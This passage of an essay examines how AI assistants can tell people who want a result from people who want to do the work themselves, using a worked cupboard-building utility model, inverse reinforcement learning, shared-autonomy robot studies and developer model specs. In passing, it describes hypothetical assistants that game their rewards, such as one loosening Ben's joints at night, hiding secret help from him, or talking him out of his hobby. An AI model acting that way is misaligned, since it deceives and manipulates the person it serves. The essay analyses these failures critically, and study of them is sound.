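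Ben's assistant can also learn from watching his woodwork, but he values doing the work himself, and the reward function can represent that. It takes the two players' actions as separate inputs, so a designer can assign a high reward when Ben cuts a joint and a low one when the robot makes the same cut. Under Ann's θ, the two rewards would be equal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses a version with no world state, in which the reward depends only on the human's action, the assistant's action and the human's preference. In each round, the human moves first and the assistant responds to her action. "Ben builds and the assistant passes the glue" and "Ben waits and the assistant builds" are different inputs, so they can earn different rewards.

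### Rewards that leave out who acted

Designers often don't use this room. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves use a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the state, with θ as the weights, to get a faster algorithm. If the state describes only the kitchen, the final state is the same whether Ben builds the cupboard over a winter or the assistant builds it in a night, and so is the reward for reaching that state. Learning more about θ would not help, because the two cases get the same reward for every value of θ.

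Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a human and a robot preparing a meal. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or a soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, she and the robot can each prepare one unit. Both earn 1 if they complete the recipe she had in mind and 0 if they don't. This reward is sensible for someone who is hungry, but someone who wanted to cook the meal herself for her mother would also earn 1 if the robot had prepared everything.

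*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing on a larger scale. The researchers trained an assistant to help people build houses from blocks in Minecraft. The human sees a blueprint, and the assistant has to guess it from her actions. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, whoever places it. The researchers judged the assistant by how much of the house the pair finished and how few actions the human needed. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut her actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. This is a good result for people copying a blueprint that a researcher gave them, but many people play Minecraft because they like building, and for them fewer actions means less of what they enjoy.

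In an earlier attempt, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can act instead.

One fix is to add a record to the state, such as a list of who cut each joint. The winter and the night then end in different states, so a reward defined on states alone can differ between them. Scoring Ben's share once, in the finished cupboard, is safer than rewarding each cut as he makes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for every joint Ben cut would do best to loosen his joints at night so that he had more to cut in the morning.

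### The cupboard in numbers

Let D be 1 if the cupboard exists by spring, whoever built it, and 0 if it does not. Let O be Ben's share in building it, from 0 to 1, with O = 0 if there is no finished cupboard. His utility is then

U = v·D + w·O

where v is the weight he puts on having the cupboard and w the weight he puts on building it. For Ben, let v = 3 and w = 7. Ann's weights might be 10 and 0. The numbers are invented, and only their ratio affects the choice, since doubling both changes nothing. Because the assistant can't be certain how things will turn out, it compares expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability.

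If the assistant leaves Ben alone, he has a 0.4 chance of finishing, and success is worth the full 10, so the expected utility is 4.0. If it builds the cupboard itself, D is certain and O is 0, so the expected utility is 3. If it coaches him, his chance rises to 0.8, but his share of the work falls to 0.9. Success is then worth 3 + 7 × 0.9 = 9.3, and the expected utility is 0.8 × 9.3 = 7.44.

If the assistant acts only as a backstop, Ben is certain to get the cupboard, which is worth 3, and he still has his 0.4 chance of the other 7, for a total of 5.8. Knowing that help is there may make him try less hard, and if that cuts his chance to 0.2, the total is 4.4. The assistant can also coach him and step in if he still fails.

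| What the AI does | Chance of a cupboard | Ben's expected share | Ben's expected utility | Value if only D counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Builds it | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Coaches him | 0.8 | 0.72 | 7.44 | 2.4 |
| Backstop | 1 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Backstop, and he tries less hard | 1 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Coaches, with a backstop | 1 | 0.72 | 8.04 | 3.0 |

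Building the cupboard for Ben is worth v, and leaving him alone is worth his chance of success times (v + w). So building beats leaving him alone only if that chance is below v/(v + w), which is 0.3. With Ann's weights the threshold is 1, so the assistant should build unless she is certain to manage by herself.

The backstop is worth v plus w times whatever chance Ben still has of succeeding, so it is never worse than building the cupboard straight away. The model doesn't include delay or spoiled oak, either of which could change this. The backstop also beats leaving him alone, unless it makes him so lazy that his chance drops below one in seven. Adding a backstop to coaching is better than coaching alone only if his chance as a coached beginner stays above about 0.7.

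An AI that counts only D values building at 3 and coaching at 2.4, so it prefers building. It is indifferent between building at once and any of the backstops, because it gets the cupboard either way. Even a slight preference for speed, or for sparing the human effort, would then make it build at once.

### What is left for the AI to do

The assistant cannot supply O by doing the work in Ben's place, but it can still influence O, because whether Ben builds the cupboard depends partly on circumstances the assistant can affect. Coaching raised his expected share from 0.4 to 0.72, even though it lowered the share he would have in a success.

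The most direct way to raise the chance of O is to teach. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* on 33 people learning to race drones in a simulator. They used shared autonomy, in which a machine combines the user's commands with its own. Their coach estimated the learner's skill at each gate and gave more help to novices and at difficult moments. They compared it with a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule and one that intervened as little as it could while keeping the drone safe and on course. When the learners flew without help after about 40 minutes of practice, lap times had fallen by 27.9% for those trained by the adaptive coach, 11.3% for those on the fixed schedule and 6.2% for those with the minimal helper.

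Each group had only eleven people, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Nobody practised without a coach, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. Still, the group with the adaptive coach reliably got faster and crashed less, which is consistent with the row of the table in which coaching is worthwhile.

A coach needs an objective separate from the learner's only when it wants him to become more independent than he cares to be. Wang and colleagues argue that coaching cannot be an assistance game, because the two players want different things. Their learner wants a good lap now and is happy to rely on the machine, while the coach's reward depends on how well he would fly without it. Their argument holds for a learner who cares only about the lap. But Ben's own reward already includes w·O, so an assistant that shares his reward will coach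 him without any further aim.

Removing obstacles may often matter more. The assistant can order the hinges, find a free bench at the community workshop, or deal with the insurance claim that would have taken up Ben's Saturday. None of this is woodwork, so his share in making the cupboard stays at 1 while his chance of finishing it goes up.

Standing ready to help might weaken Ben's effort, but it can also strengthen it. A nervous beginner may never make the first cut in expensive oak unless he knows that somebody can rescue the job. For him, standing ready raises the chance of O from zero.

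The assistant can also hold back. In an assistance game, doing nothing is one of the available actions, and the assistant chooses it when it has the highest expected reward. For example, the assistant might leave the oak in the garage and wait until Ben asks before mentioning a neat solution to the corner joint. An engineer who looks only at the assistant's output might mistake this for idleness.

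### How much weight people put on doing it themselves

Ben's w of 7 out of 10 is an assumption. Economists have measured something related, the weight that people put on choosing for themselves. This is hard to isolate because people usually also expect to choose better than someone else would. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) separated the two reasons in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*. They first gave each participant ten choices between lotteries, adjusting one prize until the person was indifferent between two lotteries. They then asked how much the person would pay to pick one of the two, rather than have someone else pick. The first step holds D in the formula fixed, so any payment in the second step must be for O.

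Among 1,422 people, the average payment was worth 5.2% of the expected utility at stake. About 54% would pay to choose for themselves, 19% put no value on doing so, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. For the last group, w is negative, so an assistant that kept handing decisions back to them would make them worse off by their own standards.

When a coin toss replaced the other person, the average payment fell by half. This suggests that people were paying partly to keep another person from deciding for them, so it is hard to tell how much they would pay to keep an AI from doing so.

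Another experiment found a somewhat larger premium. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about the chances, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings for control.

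If Ben's w were only 5% of the total, building the cupboard for him would be better than leaving him alone unless his chance of success was above 0.95. But these experiments show that people will pay for control even over choices that hardly matter to them, such as picking a lottery. They provide little evidence of how large w can get for a winter project like the cupboard.

The weight also seems to vary with the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), travel tasks averaged 2.40, creative work 1.93, and mental health and emotional support 1.51. Extreme worry that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling was associated with scores only about 0.3 points lower than no worry,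 while complete trust in the AI was associated with scores about 1.9 points higher than no trust. A low score for a task can therefore mean that people want to do it themselves or that they expect the AI to do it badly.

### Secret help and three theories of welfare

The design that copies Ben's utility function into the machine can use the formula unchanged, provided that the term for O is "that Ben builds it" and not "that I build it". The design that aims at his welfare needs a theory of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

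The three differ most clearly over secret help. Suppose the night-time repairs to Ben's joints guarantee that the cupboard gets built but cut his true share to 0.2, while he believes it is 1. Under his own utility function, this is worth 3 + 1.4 = 4.4, which is better than a cupboard he had no part in but much worse than open coaching with a backstop (8.04).

For a hedonist, only pleasant and unpleasant experience counts, and Ben's pleasure depends on what he believes. If believing that he built the cupboard pleases him as much as having built it, secret help scores the full 10, and a hedonist AI chooses it. The risk that he finds out gives the AI some reason for caution. But even if discovery would destroy all his pleasure in the cupboard, secret help is still the best choice as long as the chance of discovery is below about one in five. This safeguard weakens as assistants get better at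 hiding their help. The AI also has no deep reason to use real oak. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that a hedonist must hold that the experience machine would make a person's life go better.

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that his desires are actually fulfilled, whether or not he feels they are. Ben wants to build the cupboard himself. Secret help mostly leaves that desire unfulfilled, however pleased he is, so it scores 4.4 and the AI coaches him openly. It builds Ann's cupboard for her. In both cases it acts as it would if it used the copied utility function. The two designs differ over desires that have little to do with the person's own life, such as the picnicker's wish to save the child, which many desire theorists don't count toward her welfare.

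Objective list theories allow that some things are good for a person even if he neither enjoys nor wants them. The Happier Lives Institute names success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health as classic items. Secret help does badly if the list includes real achievement, and worse if it also includes knowledge, because the help leaves Ben mistaken about how he spent his winter. So this AI also coaches him openly.

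Ann's case is a problem for the list because, if achievement is worth 7 to everyone, coaching with a backstop scores 8.04 for her too, against 3 for simply building the cupboard. A defender of the list can fairly reply that pleasure is also on it, so Ann's boredom counts against the coaching. But the decision then depends on the relative weights of boredom and achievement, which a list doesn't include.

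*Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing, does not choose between these theories. It describes a cycle in which developing virtues helps people reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness. Open coaching that goes well follows roughly this pattern, so an AI doesn't need to know which theory is true. Secret help is harder because it offers Ben more happiness but less achievement. To decide whether to pick up the chisel at night, an AI must give some weight to both happiness and achievement, even if its designers haven't chosen a theory.

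### Weak points of the model

The least certain number in the table is Ben's share under coaching. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.9, coaching would be worth 5.76, slightly less than the plain backstop. Nobody has a good way to measure such a share. In the drone study, a number between 0 and 1 set how far the coach overrode the learner on each control. That number could serve as the share, but the learners controlled only roll and yaw, while the computer handled thrust and pitch throughout. A pilot with no help from the coach would therefore have a share of 1 if only roll and yaw count, but 0.5 if all four controls do. Laidlaw and colleagues could count the blocks each player placed, but this would give a block in the foundation the same weight as one in a difficult roof.

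Neither method captures understanding, which matters for whether the result is an achievement. Worse, an AI that maximises a crude measure of O will exploit it. If O is the fraction of hammer blows that are Ben's, the assistant can score highly by making every decision and cutting every board, as long as it leaves the hammering to Ben.

The formula also assumes that each extra bit of O is worth the same. A purist might count the cupboard as his own only if nobody helped at all. Coaching is then worth only 2.4 to him, and he would rather try alone. Other people seem to want only a small part in the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a finding that people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can have a small effect on the predicted result. For them, the first tenth of O may be worth more than the rest.

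O and D also don't always add. The formula gives Ben 3 points for a cupboard that the assistant built from his oak, though he might well prefer to keep the oak and have an empty kitchen. If he wanted the outcome to depend on him, as the marathon runner did, a backstop takes away his 7 points and gives him only 3, which is less than he would get if the assistant left him alone. A designer can add terms for such cases, but the assistant has to estimate a weight for each new term.

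Finally, the assistance game assumes that θ is fixed and that the human knows it, but people often have to find out what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a human who learns what she likes by trying options, while the robot sees which ones she picks but not how much she enjoys them. They found that people who choose better alone do not necessarily do better with the robot's help, because the result also depends on how well their choices show the robot what they have learned. If Ben discovers in his second weekend that he hates sanding, an assistant that settled on his weights on the first day would keep saving the sanding for him.

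The choice is harder when the AI's help changes what the person wants. Good coaching might make Ben care more about woodwork, while having a few cupboards built for him might make him stop caring. If the AI scores each outcome by whatever Ben wants in the end, it can score highly by talking him out of his hobby. Once his weights are 10 and 0, like Ann's, it can build the cupboard overnight and score 10, whereas the best it could score under his original weights was 8.04. Scoring every option by the weights he has today removes that incentive, but the AI would then keep coaching him even if he had genuinely lost interest in woodwork.

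## How an AI could tell who wants the result and who wants to do it

The cupboard formula produced sensible advice about Ben because it already contained his weights. A real assistant has to estimate them, and the request may not help, because Ann and Ben might both ask for a cupboard in the same words.

### When effort looks like a mistake

Inverse reinforcement learning lets a machine infer what people want from what they do. It needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and a common one is that people are noisy maximisers, who usually choose the option they value most but sometimes choose a worse one. The worse an option is, the less often they choose it. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its value.

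Suppose a designer assumes that Ben gains 3 points from having a cupboard and loses 0.05 points for each hour he spends getting it. Buying one takes an hour and is worth 2.95 points, while building one takes sixty hours and is worth 0. This model gives Ben about a one in twenty chance of building. If he also builds a bookcase and a bed, with the same points and hours for each, the chance of all three choices is about one in 8,000. With no other term to adjust, the program can only account for these choices by treating Ben as choosing almost at random, which would make it seem that he needs a machine to take over. If the designer adds 7 points for building the cupboard himself, building is worth 7 points, and the model gives Ben a 98% chance of building.

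*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applies the noisy-maximiser model to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks while a computer helps. The model assumes that users are trying, imperfectly, to minimise a penalty that builds up at a constant rate until the robot's hand comes near an object, then more slowly as the hand gets closer. It would therefore treat someone who enjoyed steering the hand slowly around the table as someone trying to finish quickly and doing it badly. The robot's own objective also includes a penalty for departing from the user's command, because earlier research suggested that people like to stay in control. But this penalty is the same for everyone, so the robot cannot learn that one user cares about control more than another.

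An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and assume that anyone who works hard at something enjoys it. For example, a woman who walks an hour to the well every morning probably does it for the water and would rather have a tap.

### One behaviour, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching people is not enough to solve this problem. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They call the proof trivial, since one can always choose a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the person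 wants.

Ben's winter of woodwork in the garage has several possible explanations. If he wants to build a cupboard himself and is going about it sensibly, the assistant should coach him. If he just wants a cupboard and hasn't realised that shops sell them, it should get him one. If he hates woodwork and always chooses what he hates most, it should take away his saw. He may also want nothing at all and be sawing wood mechanically.

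Watching the person for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they argue that this favours wrong explanations. "Ben wants exactly the movements he makes" is very short, because it needs little more than a description of his behaviour. A realistic explanation must also describe how he forgets things, puts off the difficult parts and misjudges angles.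 A reversed version of the realistic explanation, in which Ben wants the opposite of everything he seems to want and always plans to get the opposite of what he wants, predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

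Despite this result, people often guess each other's hobbies correctly and agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine needs some too.

Fairly modest assumptions would help an assistant tell Ann from Ben. It could assume that competence carries over from one task to another, so if Ben found the cheapest brass hinges within ten minutes, he probably also knows that he could buy a cupboard. It could also assume that a person who understands an offer and turns it down prefers the alternative. An assistant that asks questions must also assume that people usually mean what they say about what they want. The theorem still applies to their answers, because answering is behaviour too, and a sufficiently odd planner could produce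 any answer.

Assistants based on language models are better placed than a robot that has only joystick movements to go on. They have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many woodworkers' explanations of why they make things they could have bought. This gives them something like the normative assumptions they need, although Ben may differ from most woodworkers.

### What a refusal is worth

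Suppose Clare, a new customer, tells the assistant that she needs a cupboard. Like Ben, she values having one at 3. She values building it herself at either 7, as he does, or 0. Based on other customers, the assistant estimates a probability of 0.3 that she wants to build it.

The assistant offers to do the job. Suppose people who want to build decline such offers 90% of the time and other people decline them 10% of the time, perhaps because they worry about the price. The chance that Clare wants to build and declines is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that she only wants the cupboard and declines is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If she declines, the probability that she wants to build it herself rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If she accepts, it falls to about 0.045.

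A second refusal would raise the probability to 0.97 if it were independent of the first, but it rarely is. If Clare distrusts the machine on Monday, she will probably still distrust it on Tuesday.

Now suppose the assistant has made no offer and only sees Clare hard at work on a cupboard, in a place with no furniture shop and no other help. She would have to do the work whether she wanted the cupboard or wanted to build it, so her effort fits both explanations equally well and the probability stays at 0.3. Effort is evidence of wanting to do a thing only if the person knew of an easier way and could have afforded it. Ben's oak is therefore quite good evidence, particularly if the boards cost him more than a finished cupboard would have.

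The assistant also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. Coaching is worth 7.44 to someone with Ben's weights. For someone who only wants the cupboard, a 0.8 chance of getting one is worth 2.4, but being coached against her wish might subtract 4, which would leave her at −1.6. Being interrupted with a question subtracts 0.2 in either case.

| What the AI does | If she wants to build it | If she only wants to have it | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value after one refusal (0.79) |
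|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds it | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Leaves her alone | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Coaches her | 7.44 | −1.6 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Asks, then builds or coaches | 7.24 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.3 |

Coaching her is better than building the cupboard for her only if the probability that she wants to build it herself is above about 0.51. If that probability is 0.3 and the assistant has to act at once, it should build the cupboard. If it can ask her first, it should, because asking is worth about 4.1 and building only 3. Asking is still worthwhile after a refusal, because she may have refused because of the price.

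These figures assume that Clare's answer is correct. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking at 0.3 is worth about 3.7, which is still better than building. Some people will say they want to do a thing themselves because it sounds more admirable, and others will accept help to be polite.

Asking is not always worthwhile, because an interruption is as disruptive for a small task as for a large one. If Clare's task mattered only a tenth as much as the cupboard, asking at 0.3 would bring her a benefit of 0.13 and a harm of 0.2, so the assistant should do the task without asking. It would be very irritating, for example, if the assistant asked whether she wanted to correct each of her typing errors herself.

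The table leaves out the chance to change course. If the assistant wrongly starts coaching Clare, she can complain after ten minutes and it can build the cupboard instead, so she would lose much less than 4. If it wrongly builds the cupboard, it has already used the wood. An assistant that cannot ask therefore has a reason to begin with whatever it can most easily undo.

### Who steers the robot arm

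In assistive robotics, engineers can vary the machine's share of the work as finely as they like and see how much of it people choose. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to make a robot arm pick up objects. A weighted average set the direction in which the arm moved:

direction = α × computer's command + (1 − α) × user's command

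The user steered alone when α was 0, and the computer did when α was 1. Even at 1, the arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick, so she could always stop it.

In one part of the study, the researchers set α without telling the participants its value. The participants then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". Their sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an event, fell as the computer's share rose. The arm also took shorter paths when the computer did more. Across 120 attempts, longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of agency (a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

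The computer's share affected both the path people took and how much they felt in control, so the two would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. The correlation therefore does not show that taking a longer path makes people feel in control. The 120 attempts also came from only 24 people, so they are weaker evidence than 120 independent attempts would be. The trade-off was not strict, since some participants took a nearly direct path with a lot of help and still did not feel that they had lost control.

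In the other part, participants set α themselves with a dial, from fully manual to fully automatic. Each made eight attempts to pick up either a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and the researchers told them speed did not matter. Someone who simply wanted to do the work could have turned the dial to zero, but participants did so in 4.7% of the 192 trials. They kept it near full autonomy in 20.3% and near 0.5 in 53.6%.

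The dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and in two-thirds of them the participant did not move it during the attempt. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point may have influenced the choices, and that using the dial while steering may have been too much trouble. People who wanted to share the work equally and people who had no preference would both have left the dial at 0.5. Starting it at 0.2 for some participants and 0.8 for others would help to tell them apart.

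The participants came from a university's pool of volunteers, and people who need a robot arm to eat or drink may feel differently. Collier and colleagues summarise a study by Kim and colleagues, who compared manual control with full autonomy over three weeks among people with spinal cord injuries. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but at the end users were on average more satisfied with manual control. According to Javdani and colleagues, the two modes were about equally fast, so these users accepted extra effort to keep control but did not have to wait longer.

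Javdani and colleagues expected people to give up control for speed. They compared two systems with ten people experienced in robotics. The cautious system helped more as the hand got closer to an object, while the eager one helped from the start by moving in a direction that suited all the likely objects. Participants were faster with the eager system and used the joysticks less, but they leaned towards the cautious one, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (cautious) to 7 (eager). With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant.

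Some of them may have objected more to how the eager system moved than to its help. One complained of unexpected movements, and those who preferred the cautious system were often pushing against the eager one. The preference also depended on the task. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, again found no significant preference when people picked up objects. But people preferred the eager system for the harder task of spearing a bite of food with a fork on the robot's hand. They found it most helpful when it turned the fork the right way and brought it close to the food, which took the longest under manual control.

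*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 24 wheelchair users, all but one of whom had limited or no use of their arms and hands. At a trade fair in Düsseldorf, each of them guided a robot arm to take a box from a shelf and put it in a basket. The system suggested directions of movement, and the users chose among them with head movements, a joystick or large buttons. Afterwards, the researchers asked the users how much automation they would like, from none (0) to complete (10). The most common answer was 5, most of the others were lower, and nobody chose the highest levels.

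The participants agreed they needed some automation, but they disliked the idea of complete automation because they did not want to depend on technical devices. This is better evidence about the people who would use such arms, though they were rating modes they had not tried. The system offered neither full autonomy nor full manual control, and some participants asked for full manual control. The middle of a scale is also an easy answer for someone who is unsure.

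Not every study finds a preference. In two experiments with 20 people each, *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in workload or preference between two ways of guiding a simulated robot along a forest path past pools of toxic waste. With one method, users could take over the steering from the autopilot when they wished. With the other, they left the autopilot on and could shift its route to one side. People had complained of "fighting against the robot" with an earlier design, in which the robot returned to its own route as soon as they let go. Details like that may affect people's answers as much as the amount of automation does.

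### Wanting control and wanting to achieve something

Hardly anyone regards picking up a water bottle as an accomplishment, although a person relearning to use her arm after a stroke might. These studies therefore mostly measured a wish for control, meaning that people want the machine to do what they tell it to, when they tell it. Ben's wish is different, because he wants to make the cupboard through his own skill and effort. An arm that instantly obeyed every thought would give its user perfect control but leave her nothing difficult to do. Dora gives up much of her control when she lets a guide choose the route and the hour, but she still climbs the mountain.

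An assistant that confuses these wishes will offer the wrong help. It might offer joystick lessons to someone who wants control of her robot arm at dinner, or offer Ben a machine that follows his instructions more closely when he wants to build a cupboard himself.

To find out why a person refuses help, the assistant can change one feature of its offer at a time. For example, it might offer a tool that is just as obedient but easier to use. Someone who wants control will probably take it, but someone who wants to achieve the goal themselves may not. A few good examples of the machine's work might persuade someone who doubts its quality. They are unlikely to persuade someone who refuses for the reason Goldau's participants gave, because that person would still depend on a device, however good the arm was.

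The feeling of control is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which more automation strengthened people's sense of agency. In one, people credited themselves with improvements that came from a machine's help, even though they knew it was helping. An assistant that only monitored how much in control Ben felt might take over most of his woodwork without detecting any change.

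### What developers tell their models about reliance

The developers of the leading assistants have published rules on when a model should do a task for someone and when it should help her do it herself. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, which describes how its model Claude should behave and is also used in training. *Claude's Constitution* says that a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable if she "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest.

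Claude therefore does the task itself unless it has a reason not to. In effect, it assumes that most people don't want to do the task themselves, which is probably right for code but less obviously right for a wedding speech. Someone who asks for help with a speech may want a finished speech or may want help putting her own feelings into words, and she might not think to say which.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to consider a person's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. They warn against assuming too much about what somebody "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But they also list unnecessary questions about simple tasks among the things that make a model annoying. The numbers for Clare support roughly this policy, although Askell and Carlsmith don't explain how to judge whether a question is worth asking.

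Under another of their rules, Claude should make it clear when it is giving less help than it could, and not pretend to be doing its best. It could therefore give Edith one hint about her conjecture, as long as it told her that it was holding back the rest of the argument.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

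That suits Ben, but Ann might not want to get better at making cupboards. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, so the natural reading is that Ann should get her cupboard without a lesson. The new Spec's section on context also explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's view of what a person wants. If Clare explains once that she likes to do her own woodwork but not her own accounts, an assistant that remembers this does not have to ask about every shelf and invoice. It should still check now and then, because she may lose interest in woodwork.

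Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may depart from its constitution, and OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds the new version much like the old one in substance in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Telling Ann from Ben is difficult, and his main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

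### What a person would endorse on reflection

Anthropic's test has advantages over simply obeying each request. A student who wants to learn to write might ask for a finished essay because she is tired. Her request is sincere, but it conflicts with a goal she holds more firmly, and she may well regret getting the essay. The test takes account of that goal without forcing lessons on Ann, who would still not want to build a cupboard after thinking it over. It also gives a developer a reason not to encourage dependence for the sake of revenue, since few people would approve of that on reflection.

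The test is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it takes people's calm judgments as better evidence of what they want than their hurried ones. Most people, at least when calm, would accept that about themselves.

However, the student usually hasn't done this reflection, so the assistant has to predict what she would think if she considered the matter properly. She can't easily prove the prediction wrong, because if she says she really does just want the essay, a determined paternalist can always reply that she hasn't reflected enough. The prediction also depends on what kind of reflection the assistant imagines. Clare might think differently about the cupboard after a week of talking to woodworkers than after a week of talking to busy parents.

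People may also be more ambitious when they reflect than when they act. Many of us would endorse learning Portuguese, baking our own bread and doing our own accounts, but don't intend to spend our evenings that way. An assistant that went by what people endorse on reflection would coach too many of them. Long reliance on an assistant could cause the opposite error. A person whose assistant has written her letters for five years might sincerely approve of the arrangement partly because she has forgotten what she liked about writing them.

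Scanlon's symbolic reason for choice also counts against an assistant that grants only requests it expects the person to still endorse after reflection. In their document, Askell and Carlsmith do not go that far, because they also tell Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. But they leave Claude to weigh that right against the person's long-term wellbeing.

It is safer for the assistant to use the test to decide when to ask than to overrule the answer. If the student has said before that she wants to learn, her request for a finished essay is ambiguous, and it is worth asking her one question. Better still, she can do the reflecting in advance, so that the assistant does not have to imagine her judgment. For example, she might tell it before she starts to give her comments but never paragraphs, even if she later begs for them.

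She may still beg on Thursday night. The assistant can remind her of Sunday's instruction and offer to help with the paragraph she is stuck on. If she replies that she has changed her mind, it can't reliably tell whether she really has or is just tired. For an essay that she could write again next week, it should probably do as she asks. It has more reason to withhold the answer to a puzzle she has worked on for a year until morning, because she can still get the answer then, but once she has been told it she can no longer find it herself.

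## What experiments show about AI help, ownership and persistence

Whether an assistant should write a tired student's essay for her depends partly on how the help affects her afterwards. She might care less about the essay, or find the next one harder to write alone. The cupboard formula used invented numbers for such effects. Researchers have measured some of them, mostly in short experiments with paid volunteers.

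### When a model writes the goals

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language model writes people's personal goals for them. Early in 2026, the researchers recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made a New Year's resolution, asked each to write at least 100 words about the past year, and then randomly split them into two groups. One group read a short explanation of what makes a goal well formed and wrote three goals of their own. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on what each person had written, and the participants typed these out word for word so that both groups had some typing to do.

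The model's goals were much better formed, meaning more specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. They averaged 4.69 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. This gap gives a *d* of 2.26, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large. Another model scored the goals, but human raters who scored 90 of them found a similar gap.

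But participants felt more ownership of goals they had written themselves, and more commitment to them. Chi and colleagues measured psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own, with statements such as "I feel like these are my goals". On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had written their own goals averaged 6.22 and the others 4.19 (*d* = 1.38). Commitment averaged 6.05 and 4.53 (*d* = 1.19). People with the better-formed goals were also less confident of reaching them, although the researchers had predicted they would be at least as confident.

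Two weeks later, 332 of the participants answered a second survey. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of their three goals, compared with 46.6% of those with the model's goals. People who had written their own goals also remembered them better, even though the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

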